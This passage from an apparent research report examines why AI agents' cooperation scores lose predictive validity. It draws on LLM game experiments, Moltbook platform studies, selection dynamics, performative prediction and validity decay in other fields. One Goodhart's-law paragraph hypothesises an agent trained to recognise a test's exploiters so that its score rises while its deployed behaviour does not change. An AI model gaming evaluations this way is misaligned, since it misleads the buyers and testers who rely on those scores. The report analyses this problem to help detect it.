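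### Norm formation in experiments

A reputation system also needs a shared norm for interpreting past actions. An agent that sees only that its new partner defected last round cannot tell whether the partner cheated someone or refused to cooperate with a cheater. Tewolde suggests that reputation may have done badly in *CoopEval* because the agents saw each other's histories but had no way to agree on how to interpret them. The two reputation conditions can therefore test whether models form a common norm unaided.

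The models mostly formed only half of a norm. They punished partners that had just defected, as described earlier, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet. A good record therefore did little to help an agent. A language model that classified the written reasoning found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of the decisions made under reputation, and almost never found an appeal to a social norm.

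The same conditions worked far better in a fifth game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best move as long as the others cooperate too. The best joint outcome pays 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 under simple reputation and 4.89 under extended reputation. GPT-4o rose from 3.25 to 5.00 under the simple version. Models that changed partners every round could apparently settle on a convention when nobody gained by breaking it, but they had much more trouble with a norm that required them to give up points now for the sake of their record. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the records from that of playing many rounds, because no condition had changing partners without records.

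Other experiments have used the donor game, in which one player can accept a loss to give another a larger gain. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had models play it only with copies of themselves and showed them only the previous round. This design cannot show whether models from different developers would arrive at the same norm, which matters more on an open platform.

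### Norms and rules on Moltbook

The largest record of agents interacting outside experiments comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,335 agents and just over a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. In each of 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they grouped posts by similarity and had a language model judge whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each group followed a clear norm. The model found a clear norm in at least one group in 130 of these communities.

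Feng and colleagues also looked for enforcement. A token-trading scheme called mbc-20 had flooded the site with automated posts, which made up 57% of all posts. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts that discussed the scheme and classified 305 of them as complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached.

This is weak evidence of norms in the sense used here. A recurring pattern is a norm only if agents expect it and object to departures, but the judge also labelled groups of automated mbc-20 posts as norms. There were about 600,000 such posts and 305 complaints, and the study does not show that any agent stopped posting because another complained. Complaints from unaffected communities could be enforcement across community boundaries, as Feng and colleagues conclude, but they would also appear if language models object to spam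 wherever they see it.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether contact with others changes individual agents. They first compared blocks of ten posts by an agent with the agent's next ten. The later posts did not move closer in content to the earlier posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. In a second test, they compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on a post with the 20 it made afterward. The later posts were no closer in content to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones, beyond the change measured with random posts from the same day.

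Feng and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about feedback. In 71% of 9,214 cases, an agent's posts matched its stated persona less well after its most upvoted post than before it. But this match weakened during agents' first week in general, so the difference may only reflect the passage of time. Li and colleagues controlled for this by shuffling votes, which makes their result more convincing. Both studies measured the content of posts, however, and an agent could learn to treat its partners differently without changing what it writes about.

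In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found few of the exchanges from which norms might develop. Their data cover 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. Of the agents whose posts received comments, 91.4% never commented in their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. These findings are compatible with the recurring patterns in *MoltNet*, because agents that follow the same instructions will write similar posts without learning from each other.

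Those instructions came from the platform. An agent's software fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server, eventually every 30 minutes, and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files and identified six changes between 31 January and about 1 March. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until the platform made it an explicit step in the checklist. Limits and filters often had large effects within days:

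- On 8 February, the platform limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours. New agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0.
- On 14 February, it banned cryptocurrency promotion from the main community. Such posts fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but only from 40.5% to 35.7% of that community's posts, because total activity fell too.

The comparison around 8 February does not isolate the rule's effect. The largest wave of mbc-20 posts came the next day, and nearly three times as many agents joined in the following week as in the week before. Many of the newcomers may have been programs that only posted tokens and would never have commented much. In the formula's terms, the mix and the setting changed together. Enforcement also seems to have been incomplete, since new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day under a limit of three.

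A checklist that an agent downloads from a site changes the agent's instructions, so it could be counted as part of either the agent or the setting. A forecast should count it as part of the setting, because the operator has changed nothing and the same agent would behave differently on a site with another checklist.

It is also uncertain how many of the accounts were autonomous agents. Li and colleagues treat every account as driven by a language model. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the busiest persistent account performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which suggests a simple script. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. A norm among scripts, or among people posting through agents,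 would be weak evidence of how language models respond to norms.

None of the three studies measured cooperation. Moltbook is good evidence that a platform's rules can change several times in a month and that agents' activity can change within days of a new rule. It is much weaker evidence that norms arising among the agents themselves will make a cooperation score obsolete, at least among agents like these.

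### When refusing a deal is the cooperative act

A change of norm can also alter what counts as cooperation. The proof that extended reputation can sustain cooperation uses a norm called *standing*. Every agent starts out in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. The norm requires agents to defect against partners in bad standing, without penalty, because cheating would otherwise go unpunished.

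Suppose a marketplace adopts this norm and 20% of an agent's counterparts are in bad standing. A test from before the change counted every accepted deal as cooperation. Three hypothetical agents show how that way of counting matters under the new norm.

| Agent | Deals with counterparts in good standing | Deals with counterparts in bad standing | Deals accepted | Acts that follow the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
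| Accepts everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Follows the norm | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If the old test had no records of standing, the first two agents would both have scored 100%. The second now accepts only 80% of deals, although its model, instructions and tools are the same. It would have refused cheats before if it could have identified them. The norm and the available information have changed, so the fall in accepted deals is ordinary concept shift, which an operator can measure by testing the agent again under the new norm.

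The meaning of the score has also changed, and repeating the old test would not reveal this. An operator who kept counting accepted deals would conclude that the first agent's score was still perfectly accurate and that the second agent had become less cooperative. But a buyer who wants agents that keep the marketplace honest should prefer the second. The score can still correctly predict whether an agent will accept deals, even after accepting them no longer represents what the buyer cares about.

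A fixed definition of cooperation, such as giving something up so that a partner gains more, would keep scores comparable over time. But it would still count refusing a cheat as defection, and so rate the second agent as less cooperative than before, which defeats the purpose of the scores. Counting acts that follow the norm also has a weakness, because it gives the agent that refuses everyone a score of 20% for refusals it would have made anyway. Testers can tell a norm follower from a defector only by comparing how it treats good and bad counterparts, so the response profile needs separate entries for the two. If testers also log each act in neutral terms (accepted or refused, with whom, and in what standing), they can recount old results when the norm changes.

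Current models might not follow such a norm reliably. To apply it, an agent has to know whether its partner's past victims were in good standing, and the models in *CoopEval* cooperated slightly less when they had this kind of information. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with built-in norms to future work, so it is still unclear how models would behave under one.

The problem also arises when a platform forbids a kind of deal. Tewolde points out that agents can cooperate with each other at the expense of others, as sellers do when they agree to keep prices high. An agent that refuses to join defects against the other sellers but cooperates with the buyers. Whether refusing should raise or lower its score depends on whose interests the score is meant to represent, which a test with only two players doesn't settle.

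## When scores and payoffs reshape the population

An agent's counterparts can change because of outside events, such as new models or platform rules, or because members of the population react to what happens within it. Users may copy the agents that earn the most, even if no one has published a score. Developers, buyers and exploiters may also react to scores if the tester publishes them.

Choosing agents by payoff and choosing them by cooperation score can push a population in opposite directions. When the models in *CoopEval* played once with no mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated the most and earned the least. Users who copied high earners would drop it, while buyers who went by the cooperation score would choose it first.

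### How payoffs change a population

*Replicator dynamics* is a standard model of how types spread when successful ones attract imitators. If type $j$ has share $p_t(j)$ and earns $f_j$ on average, while the population as a whole earns $\bar{f}$, its next share is

$$p_{t+1}(j) = p_t(j)\,\frac{f_j}{\bar{f}}$$

A type that earns 10% more than the average becomes 10% more common in one step. Each type keeps playing the same way as its share of the population changes.

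Suppose a platform starts with equal numbers of reciprocators, which cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, and exploiters, which always defect. They play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. If each pair meets for one round, an exploiter always earns 1 point more than a reciprocator would against the same partner. If each pair plays five rounds, two reciprocators earn 10 points each and two exploiters earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the exploiter outscores the reciprocator only in the first round and finishes with 7 points to the reciprocator's 4.

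| Step | Exploiters' share, one-round matches | Exploiters' share, five-round matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 37% |

Longer matches favor reciprocators instead, but only because reciprocators were common at the start. Once exploiters exceed 75% of the population, they earn more than reciprocators in five-round matches too, much as the aggressive majorities did in the simulations described earlier.

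Agent A from the first example cooperates 95% of the time with reciprocators and 20% with exploiters. If those rates held on both platforms, its score of 80% would end up 60 points too high on the first and 15 points too low on the second. Agent B, with rates of 75% and 65%, would end up cooperating more than A on the first platform and less on the second.

### Selection among six language models

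Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics on their six models, starting from equal shares and using the payoffs they had measured for each match-up. They then calculated what every model would earn in the final population, including models that had almost vanished from it. The last column below, calculated from their averages over four games, compares the six models' payoff rankings in the original and final populations.

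| Rules | Average payoff before selection | Average payoff after selection | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 0.83 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

With a mechanism in place, models that defected received lower payoffs and became rare, so selection brought the population close to universal cooperation. Defecting brought higher payoffs when there was no mechanism, and the more cooperative models died out.

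Under repetition, forecasts based on payoffs in the original population would have been much too low, by amounts that varied by model. The payoff of Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning rose from 0.627 to 0.972, while Qwen's rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The models' ranking mostly held when averaged over the games, but it could change sharply within a single game. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was second best in the original population and second worst in the final one. The payoffs for each match-up stayed fixed, so only the change in co-players can explain Qwen's fall.

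The results look tidier than those from a real platform would, for two reasons. Each match-up ran only three times, and over 1,000 steps even a small chance advantage in payoff can decide which model takes over. The analysis also excludes reputation, the mechanism under which the models cooperated least, because agents change partners under that mechanism and so there is no separate payoff for each match-up.

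### Selection in groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that selection could also destroy cooperation. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, then to turn each strategy into a program. Each of 512 simulated users had one of the six combinations of model and attitude. The users played three games for 20 rounds, in groups of either 4 or 64:

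- a public goods game, in which contributions double and all players share the result;
- a collective-risk game, in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes;
- a common-pool game, in which a resource regrows unless the players take too much.

After playing, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen other user and copied that user's combination with probability

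$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the other user's payoff minus their own and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. Because Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs from 0 to 1 and set $\beta$ to 1, even the largest possible gap gave only a 73% chance of copying. Users often copied someone who was doing worse. Occasional random changes also kept reintroducing combinations that had nearly died out.

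The table shows the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
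| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of this, while the chance for a group of 64 is practically zero.

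In the collective-risk game with groups of 64, selection raised selfish strategies by GPT-5.4 Mini to 80% of the population. The total variation distance from an even mix of the six combinations is 0.63, more than twice the largest weekly shift on OpenRouter mentioned earlier.

However, the number of selfish users is a poor measure of cooperation. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, selfish Gemini strategies made up 41% of the population, yet welfare was 91% because those strategies share the resource well in small groups. An operator who knew only the users' instructions would have expected much lower welfare.

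### Why selection led to different outcomes

Selection also reduced cooperation in *CoopEval* when there was no mechanism, which is consistent with the study by Willis and colleagues. But *CoopEval*'s results for repetition conflict with the outcomes in groups of 64, which also involved repeated play.

Group size probably explains much of this conflict. *CoopEval*'s groups had two or three members, so players could easily respond to a defection. In a group of 64, one defector hardly changes the total, and the others can respond only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone. Players in the larger study were also anonymous and could not communicate, and they saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

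Even in groups of 4, welfare did not approach *CoopEval*'s 0.992, although each contribution returned half a unit to its giver, as in *CoopEval*'s three-player version. Several other differences could explain the gap. The programs played a game with a known length of 20 rounds, and nearly all the selfish ones defected in the last round, whereas every round in *CoopEval* had an 80% chance of being followed by another. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points but let it decide each move during play. Its selection process also had no random copying or mutation, so it could remove weak performers completely.

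Group size was the only one of these features that either study varied on its own. When Willis and colleagues changed the strength of selection or let users play more games per generation, larger groups still carried the greater risk. A researcher could test whether anonymity matters by repeating the simulation with each player's record visible.

Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players in their collective-risk game but varied the size of the population the players came from. They used the same copying rule and treated each of their five models as a type. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured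 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and Qwen only at low risk.

The switch happens because a missed target exposes every member of a group to the same risk. If Qwen's missing contribution makes its group miss the target, a catastrophe leaves every member with nothing. If no catastrophe follows, Qwen keeps more than its partners, so on average it still earns more than they do. When the whole population is one group, Qwen competes only with agents it has harmed. In a larger population, it also competes with agents in other groups, many of which reached the target without it. The favourite changed at a population of just seven or eight.

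Larger groups made cooperation harder to sustain in one study, while a larger population with groups of the same size could make it more successful in the other. The favourites in the collective-risk study also changed when Huynh and colleagues weakened selection or removed one of the candidate models. They set $\beta$ to 1, as in the study with hundreds of agents, but selection was much stronger because they measured payoffs in units of up to 40, and a gap of only 2 units gave an 88% chance of copying.

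An operator can use such simulations to predict the direction of change, but not its timing. A simulated generation doesn't correspond to a set number of days, and Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and switching costs, which the slow upgrades described earlier suggest can be considerable.

### Selection across successive releases

Developers can also copy what worked when they build the next version of an agent. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) proposed an early model of this process in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents played a donor game in which each gift doubled in value for its recipient. Donors saw how much the recipient had last given, how much the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their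 own. The experiment ran for ten generations, which Vallinder and Hughes interpret as an idealised sequence of releases.

All agents in a run used the same language model. Resources grew over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for GPT-4o, and showed no reliable growth for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The five Claude runs also differed greatly. In the first generation, agents gave on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the three runs where cooperation developed, and 44% and 47% in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a population ends in mutual defection.

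Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. If one exists, two populations could differ by only a few points in a test of the first generation and by much more later. The experiment also replaced half of its agents at once, never mixed models, and used models that are now old. Because the new agents had new strategies, the experiment is better evidence of how counterparts might evolve than of how one agent's score loses validity.

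### When a published score changes what it predicts

People who act on a published score can cause the performative shift described earlier. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes predictions that bring about what they predict from those that prevent it. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the prediction can cause the death. If a hospital gives extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, it may prevent their readmission. A high cooperation score could also prevent what it predicts, if exploiters seek out the agent because of its score and it then cooperates less often than predicted.

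*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes this with a *distribution map*, $D(\theta)$, which gives the population that results when someone publishes a forecast $\theta$ and others act on it. A forecast is *performatively stable* if it is the best forecast for the population it produces. A tester could look for a stable forecast by refitting, which means publishing a forecast, observing the new population, fitting the next forecast to it and repeating.

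Consider an invented platform where a tester publishes scores for agents A and B, weighted by the share of exploiters it observed last time. When that share is high, agents that keep cooperating with exploiters, as B does, rank higher. Buyers then choose more of them, which attracts more exploiters. If the tester uses a share of $x$, suppose the new share is

$$x' = 0.2 + 0.5x$$

| Exploiter share used in scores | Resulting share | A: published score | A: actual rate | B: published score | B: actual rate |
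|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 87.5% | 76.3% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 76.3% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 71.8% |
| 32.5% | 36.3% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The gap between the exploiter share and 40% halves with each publication, so the scores approach a stable point. The level error halves too, but the ranking is temporarily wrong. The first scores correctly rank A above B, the second still rank A first although B now cooperates more, and the third are correct again.

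### When refitting converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of convergence. It depends on three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ is the most that the population can move for each unit of change in the forecast.
- The loss, which measures how bad a forecast is, has *strong convexity* $\gamma$. This is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best forecast.
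- Its *smoothness* $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the forecast or the data change. (It is unrelated to the strength of selection above.)

If new data shift the slope of the loss, the best forecast has to move until the slope is zero again. A large $\beta$ allows a large shift, while a large $\gamma$ means that a short move is enough to correct it. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Refitting converges if this factor is below 1, or

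$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. In the example, the sensitivity is the slope, 0.5, so the gap halves each time.

With a slope of 1.2 and the same starting point, the exploiter share would rise from 10% to 32%, 58%, 90% and then 100%. Each new set of scores would be out of date by more than the last until no reciprocators were left. The process would stop there only because a share cannot exceed 100%. A slope below −1 would make the forecasts overshoot in alternating directions. This could happen if exploiters stayed away whenever a tester reported that they were common.

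Pass marks can cause sudden jumps in the population. If a marketplace admits agents with a score of 0.70 or more, moving from 0.69 to 0.70 changes an agent's whole set of counterparts, so no finite sensitivity describes the response. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. If each forecast is fitted to the latest outcome, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast is stable.

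Farina and Perdomo (2026) show a way around this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. A tester can choose at random among the successive forecasts of any algorithm whose average error approaches that of the best fixed forecast. This mixture becomes stable however the population responds, even if the response depends on everything published before, but only in the sense that no fixed forecast would have fitted the resulting data better. In the example, refitting to all past outcomes instead of only the latest one brings the forecasts close to one half, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, so each forecast is still wrong by about 50 percentage points.

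Accurate forecasts need not be good for the platform, either, because a forecast can be accurate even when agents rarely cooperate. At the stable point in the table, both scores are exactly right, but exploiters account for 40% of interactions, four times the share the tester first assumed.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists knew of similar problems long before anyone scored AI agents. In what is now called the *Lucas critique*, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

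Both can apply when a marketplace introduces a pass mark of 0.70. The Lucas critique concerns the forecast of the rule's effect. The marketplace may use data from before the rule to predict that agent A will keep cooperating 80% of the time. But exploiters learn that everyone admitted is fairly cooperative, so more of them try to get in or approach the members from outside. Agent A then cooperates less, although nobody has manipulated the test and A would still score 80% on it.

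Goodhart's law predicts that a score becomes a less reliable measure when developers optimise for it. Suppose A's developer trains it to recognise the test's exploiters and cooperate with 90% of them, without changing how it treats exploiters elsewhere. Its score rises from 80% to 94%, but its behaviour in deployment stays the same. Strictly speaking, the retrained agent is a new agent, so this is not a case of an unchanged agent's score losing validity. But if only some developers do this, the scores become a worse guide to which agents are more cooperative.

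A test that developers have not seen can help show whether training for the old test inflated A's score or the counterparts reacted. If training had inflated the score, A's new score should fall back towards 80%. If only the counterparts had reacted, A would score about the same on both tests, and the gap would appear only in deployment. A tester can counter inflated scores by keeping test games secret or replacing them, but this does not address the counterparts' reactions. For those, the tester needs data on how counterparts behave under the new rule.

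### Evidence from real populations

None of these studies observed published cooperation scores changing a real population of agents. The selection results come from simulations, and Perdomo and colleagues demonstrated their theory on real credit data with simulated borrower reactions.

Evidence of performative change is scarce in other fields too. When Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues wrote *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected it. They propose an experiment to separate it from changes with other causes. The experimenter assigns one prediction to some groups of cases and the opposite prediction to the rest for a fixed period, then swaps the predictions, and repeats this many times. If cases become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. In simulated data,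 longer periods made the effect easier to detect, and the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs.

A platform could adapt this design by publishing the scores of some agents in one month and of others in the next. The published scores could all be true, whereas copying the method exactly would require false ones. If exploiters approached agents more often in the months when those agents' scores were public, the platform would have direct evidence that the scores attract exploiters. However, exploiters could remember scores from earlier months, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

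## How fast predictive validity has fallen where it was tracked

No published study appears to have measured how fast an AI agent's cooperation score loses predictive validity by tracking the score against the agent's behaviour in deployment. The closest evidence, from Kumar and colleagues, links games to simulated team tasks at a single point in time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* leaves open whether the dispositions models show in games carry over to conversations with real economic stakes. More generally, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how AI models behave in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

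Such a study would be feasible because the 41 models that Kumar and colleagues tested are open-weight. A researcher could keep exact copies, team them with newer models every few months, and check how well the original game scores still predicted the results.

So far, the rate at which predictive validity falls has been measured only for other kinds of prediction. Psychologists have tracked tests of job applicants and students, medical researchers have tracked models that predict illness and death, and OpenAI has tracked forecasts of its own models' misbehaviour. These rates are informative about cooperation scores only if validity fell for similar reasons. Between a test and a later outcome, the individuals tested, their task, or the others around them may change. Validity decay applies to a fixed agent, so the most relevant cases are those in which only the surrounding population changed.

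What a test measures and what success later depends on can each stay the same or change, which gives four combinations:

| | What success depends on stays the same | What success depends on changes |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures stays the same | A fixed agent with the same counterparts | A fixed agent with new counterparts |
| What the test measures changes | A worker who gains skill in the same job | A worker who gains skill and moves to a different job |

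Most research on people belongs in the bottom row, and a fixed agent always belongs in the top one.

### Ability tests and later performance

In personnel psychology, the criterion is the outcome a test is meant to predict. Personnel psychologists use "dynamic criteria" for three kinds of change. A group's average performance may change, individuals may change rank within the group, or the correlation between the test and performance may change. Only a fall in the correlation is a loss of ranking validity. If every trainee pilot improves by the same amount, forecasts of their performance level will be wrong, but the correlation stays the same. Pilots can also change rank without weakening the correlation, provided that those who scored high on the test keep the same overall advantage.

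Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, argued that such losses are almost universal. They collected 77 sequences of correlations from 41 articles. Each sequence followed the same people and had correlations for at least three points in time. The correlation fell in 44 of the 54 sequences that used an ability test to predict later performance, and in all 23 that used performance in the first trial or period to predict it.

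Critics had blamed earlier reports of declining validity on statistical artefacts, so Hulin and colleagues corrected for two of them. A correlation shrinks when people's results bunch together, as when experienced workers all approach the best possible result, and when the measure of performance is noisy. Without corrections, the ability tests' correlation with performance fell by 0.15 on average between the first and last measurements. In the 14 sequences that allowed both corrections, they put the average fall at 0.60 and the median at 0.29.

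The median is the safest of the corrected figures. Hulin and colleagues also give an average of 0.45 after dropping the two most extreme falls, 1.21 and 0.10, but if the original average covered 14 sequences, dropping those two would give about 0.59. The fall of 1.21 is suspicious because a correlation can fall by more than 1 only if it becomes negative.

Corrections of this kind also enlarge almost any decline. The correction for noise divides each correlation by a number below 1. If performance is equally noisy throughout, a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 might become one from 0.50 to 0.25, although the correlation halves in both cases. The larger corrected falls therefore do not show that noise had been hiding a steeper decline. None of the studies in which validity rose gave enough information for either correction, so the corrected figures describe only sequences that declined.

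None of these figures is a rate per year. The sequences for ability tests lasted from 8 minutes to nearly 22 years. Hulin and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.80 between a measurement's position in its sequence and the test's validity. This correlation measures how consistently validity fell within a sequence, but a slight, steady fall would give the same value as a steep one.

The paper discusses three explanations for the decline:

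- Practice may change which abilities a task requires.
- Practice may change people's abilities, and by more for some people than for others.
- People may compare themselves with their group, so that those below the average try harder and those above it ease off.

In a 1974 experiment that Hulin and colleagues describe, participants took ability tests before and after practising a tracking task. The tests taken after practice predicted the final trial better than the earlier tests did, but not as well as the earlier tests had predicted the first trial. Changes in ability therefore seemed to explain only part of the decline in predictive validity.

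Only the third explanation could apply to a fixed agent, because the other two depend on practice. It is also the only one that involves the surrounding population. If it is correct, a selection test can lose its ability to rank the people it selected while the group as a whole remains better than unselected applicants would have been. But it does not easily explain the declines in laboratory studies, where participants hardly interacted.

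Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, replied that the findings might have little relevance to hiring. They argued that few of the studies were field studies of a selection test and later job performance, and that the sequences predicting performance from earlier performance had limited bearing on the question. They added that Hulin and colleagues' restrictive criteria had excluded a large body of relevant data from personnel selection. Deadrick and Madigan (1990) found that the validity of cognitive ability rose over time.

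The reply weakens the claim of a general decline more than it weakens the individual results. For a cooperation score, the more serious problem is that the people in these studies were learning. Even a perfectly measured rate of decline among trainee pilots would reflect changes in both the trainees and what their training required, whereas a fixed agent does not itself change.

### Old scores and changing outcomes

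A test score could predict later performance less well because the score is old or because later performance depends on different things. Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018) separated these causes in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, using data on students with up to four consecutive years of cognitive test scores from high school and four years of college grades.

Four sets of scores and four sets of grades give 16 correlations. Comparing older and newer scores against the same year's grades isolates the effect of the scores' age, while comparing one set of scores against grades from successive years isolates the effect of changes in what the grades depend on. Dahlke and colleagues found that changes in what determined performance had much stronger effects than the age of the scores, which made only a modest difference.

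This is more useful for cooperation scores than an average decline over many tasks. A fixed agent would get the same score again, apart from noise, so its score cannot age in the first sense. The score can still age if what later behaviour depends on changes, which was the more important cause in the college study. Those changes probably came mostly from the task, as students moved on to different courses, and much less from changes in who their classmates were. The study supports the idea that a score can lose validity without any change in what it measures, but it does not show how fast this happens when counterparts change.

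Two predictors can also lose validity at different rates in the same setting. Hulin and colleagues describe research at more than 20 law schools that predicted students' grades in each of the three years. Admission test scores became less correlated with law school grades over that time, but undergraduate grades did not. The students and the outcome were the same, so the rate of decline depended on the predictor. An agent's cooperation scores might differ in the same way, since a score based mostly on play with exploiters weights the agent's response profile differently from one based mostly on play with reciprocators.

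Better predictions from a new test do not prove that the old score had decayed. Recruits to the US armed forces take an aptitude battery, and research for the Navy had found that scores from a second sitting predicted success better than scores from the first. In *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting*, Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996) considered two explanations, that the recruits' abilities had changed or that the second sitting had measured the same abilities with less error. They reviewed the evidence in work done in 1988 and 1989 and found that it did not clearly favor either explanation, though they thought real change was unlikely in this setting. If a fixed agent repeats the original games and its new score predicts better, only the second explanation can apply.

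### Clinical prediction models

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate each patient's risk of an illness or death. Researchers often test an unchanged model on later patients, and they usually report its calibration and discrimination separately. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed risks. *Discrimination* is the model's ability to rank patients by risk, measured as the chance that a patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

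A model's predicted probabilities often become less accurate (worse calibration) while its ranking of cases by risk (discrimination) holds. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination remained stable over nine years but calibration got worse. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports the same pattern in a Polish registry of intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* tested a model that predicts death from a heart infection on patients from a later period. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, a study of cancer patients, both discrimination and calibration got worse.

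| Outcome predicted | Later check | Ranking | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | Over nine years | Stable | Got worse |
| Death in intensive care | Later years of a 2010–2020 registry | Preserved | Model predicted too many deaths |
| Death within 180 days of a heart infection | Built on 2008–2017, checked on 2018–2026 | 0.73 in the later period | 27.3% predicted, 34.7% observed |
| Cancer patients' uncertainty about their illness | Later patients at the same centre | 0.72 at first, 0.66 later | Model underestimated low to moderate risks |

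The heart-infection study is weak evidence because its later check included only 123 patients. The interval for the gap between observed and predicted deaths runs from −2.4 to 18.8 percentage points, so the model may not have drifted at all. The interval for discrimination (how well the model ranked patients by risk) runs from 0.62 to 0.84, which is also too wide to show whether discrimination had changed.

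Poor calibration in later patients may also have been there from the start rather than a result of decay. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model built on 928 patients and tested, unchanged, on 152 later ones. It ranked the later patients well, at 0.88, but its calibration slope was only 0.58. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. Neither the six predictors nor the frequency of the outcome had changed significantly. The model may have fitted chance patterns in its original data, which would lower the slope on any new patients, even ones from the same week.

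The intensive-care study shows how a model can keep its ranking while individual relationships change. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between periods. The model as a whole was more stable, partly because these changes offset each other. The study distinguishes *level drift*, which can be corrected by re-estimating the baseline risk, from *structural drift*, which requires changing the predictors' weights. It found only level drift in the model as a whole.

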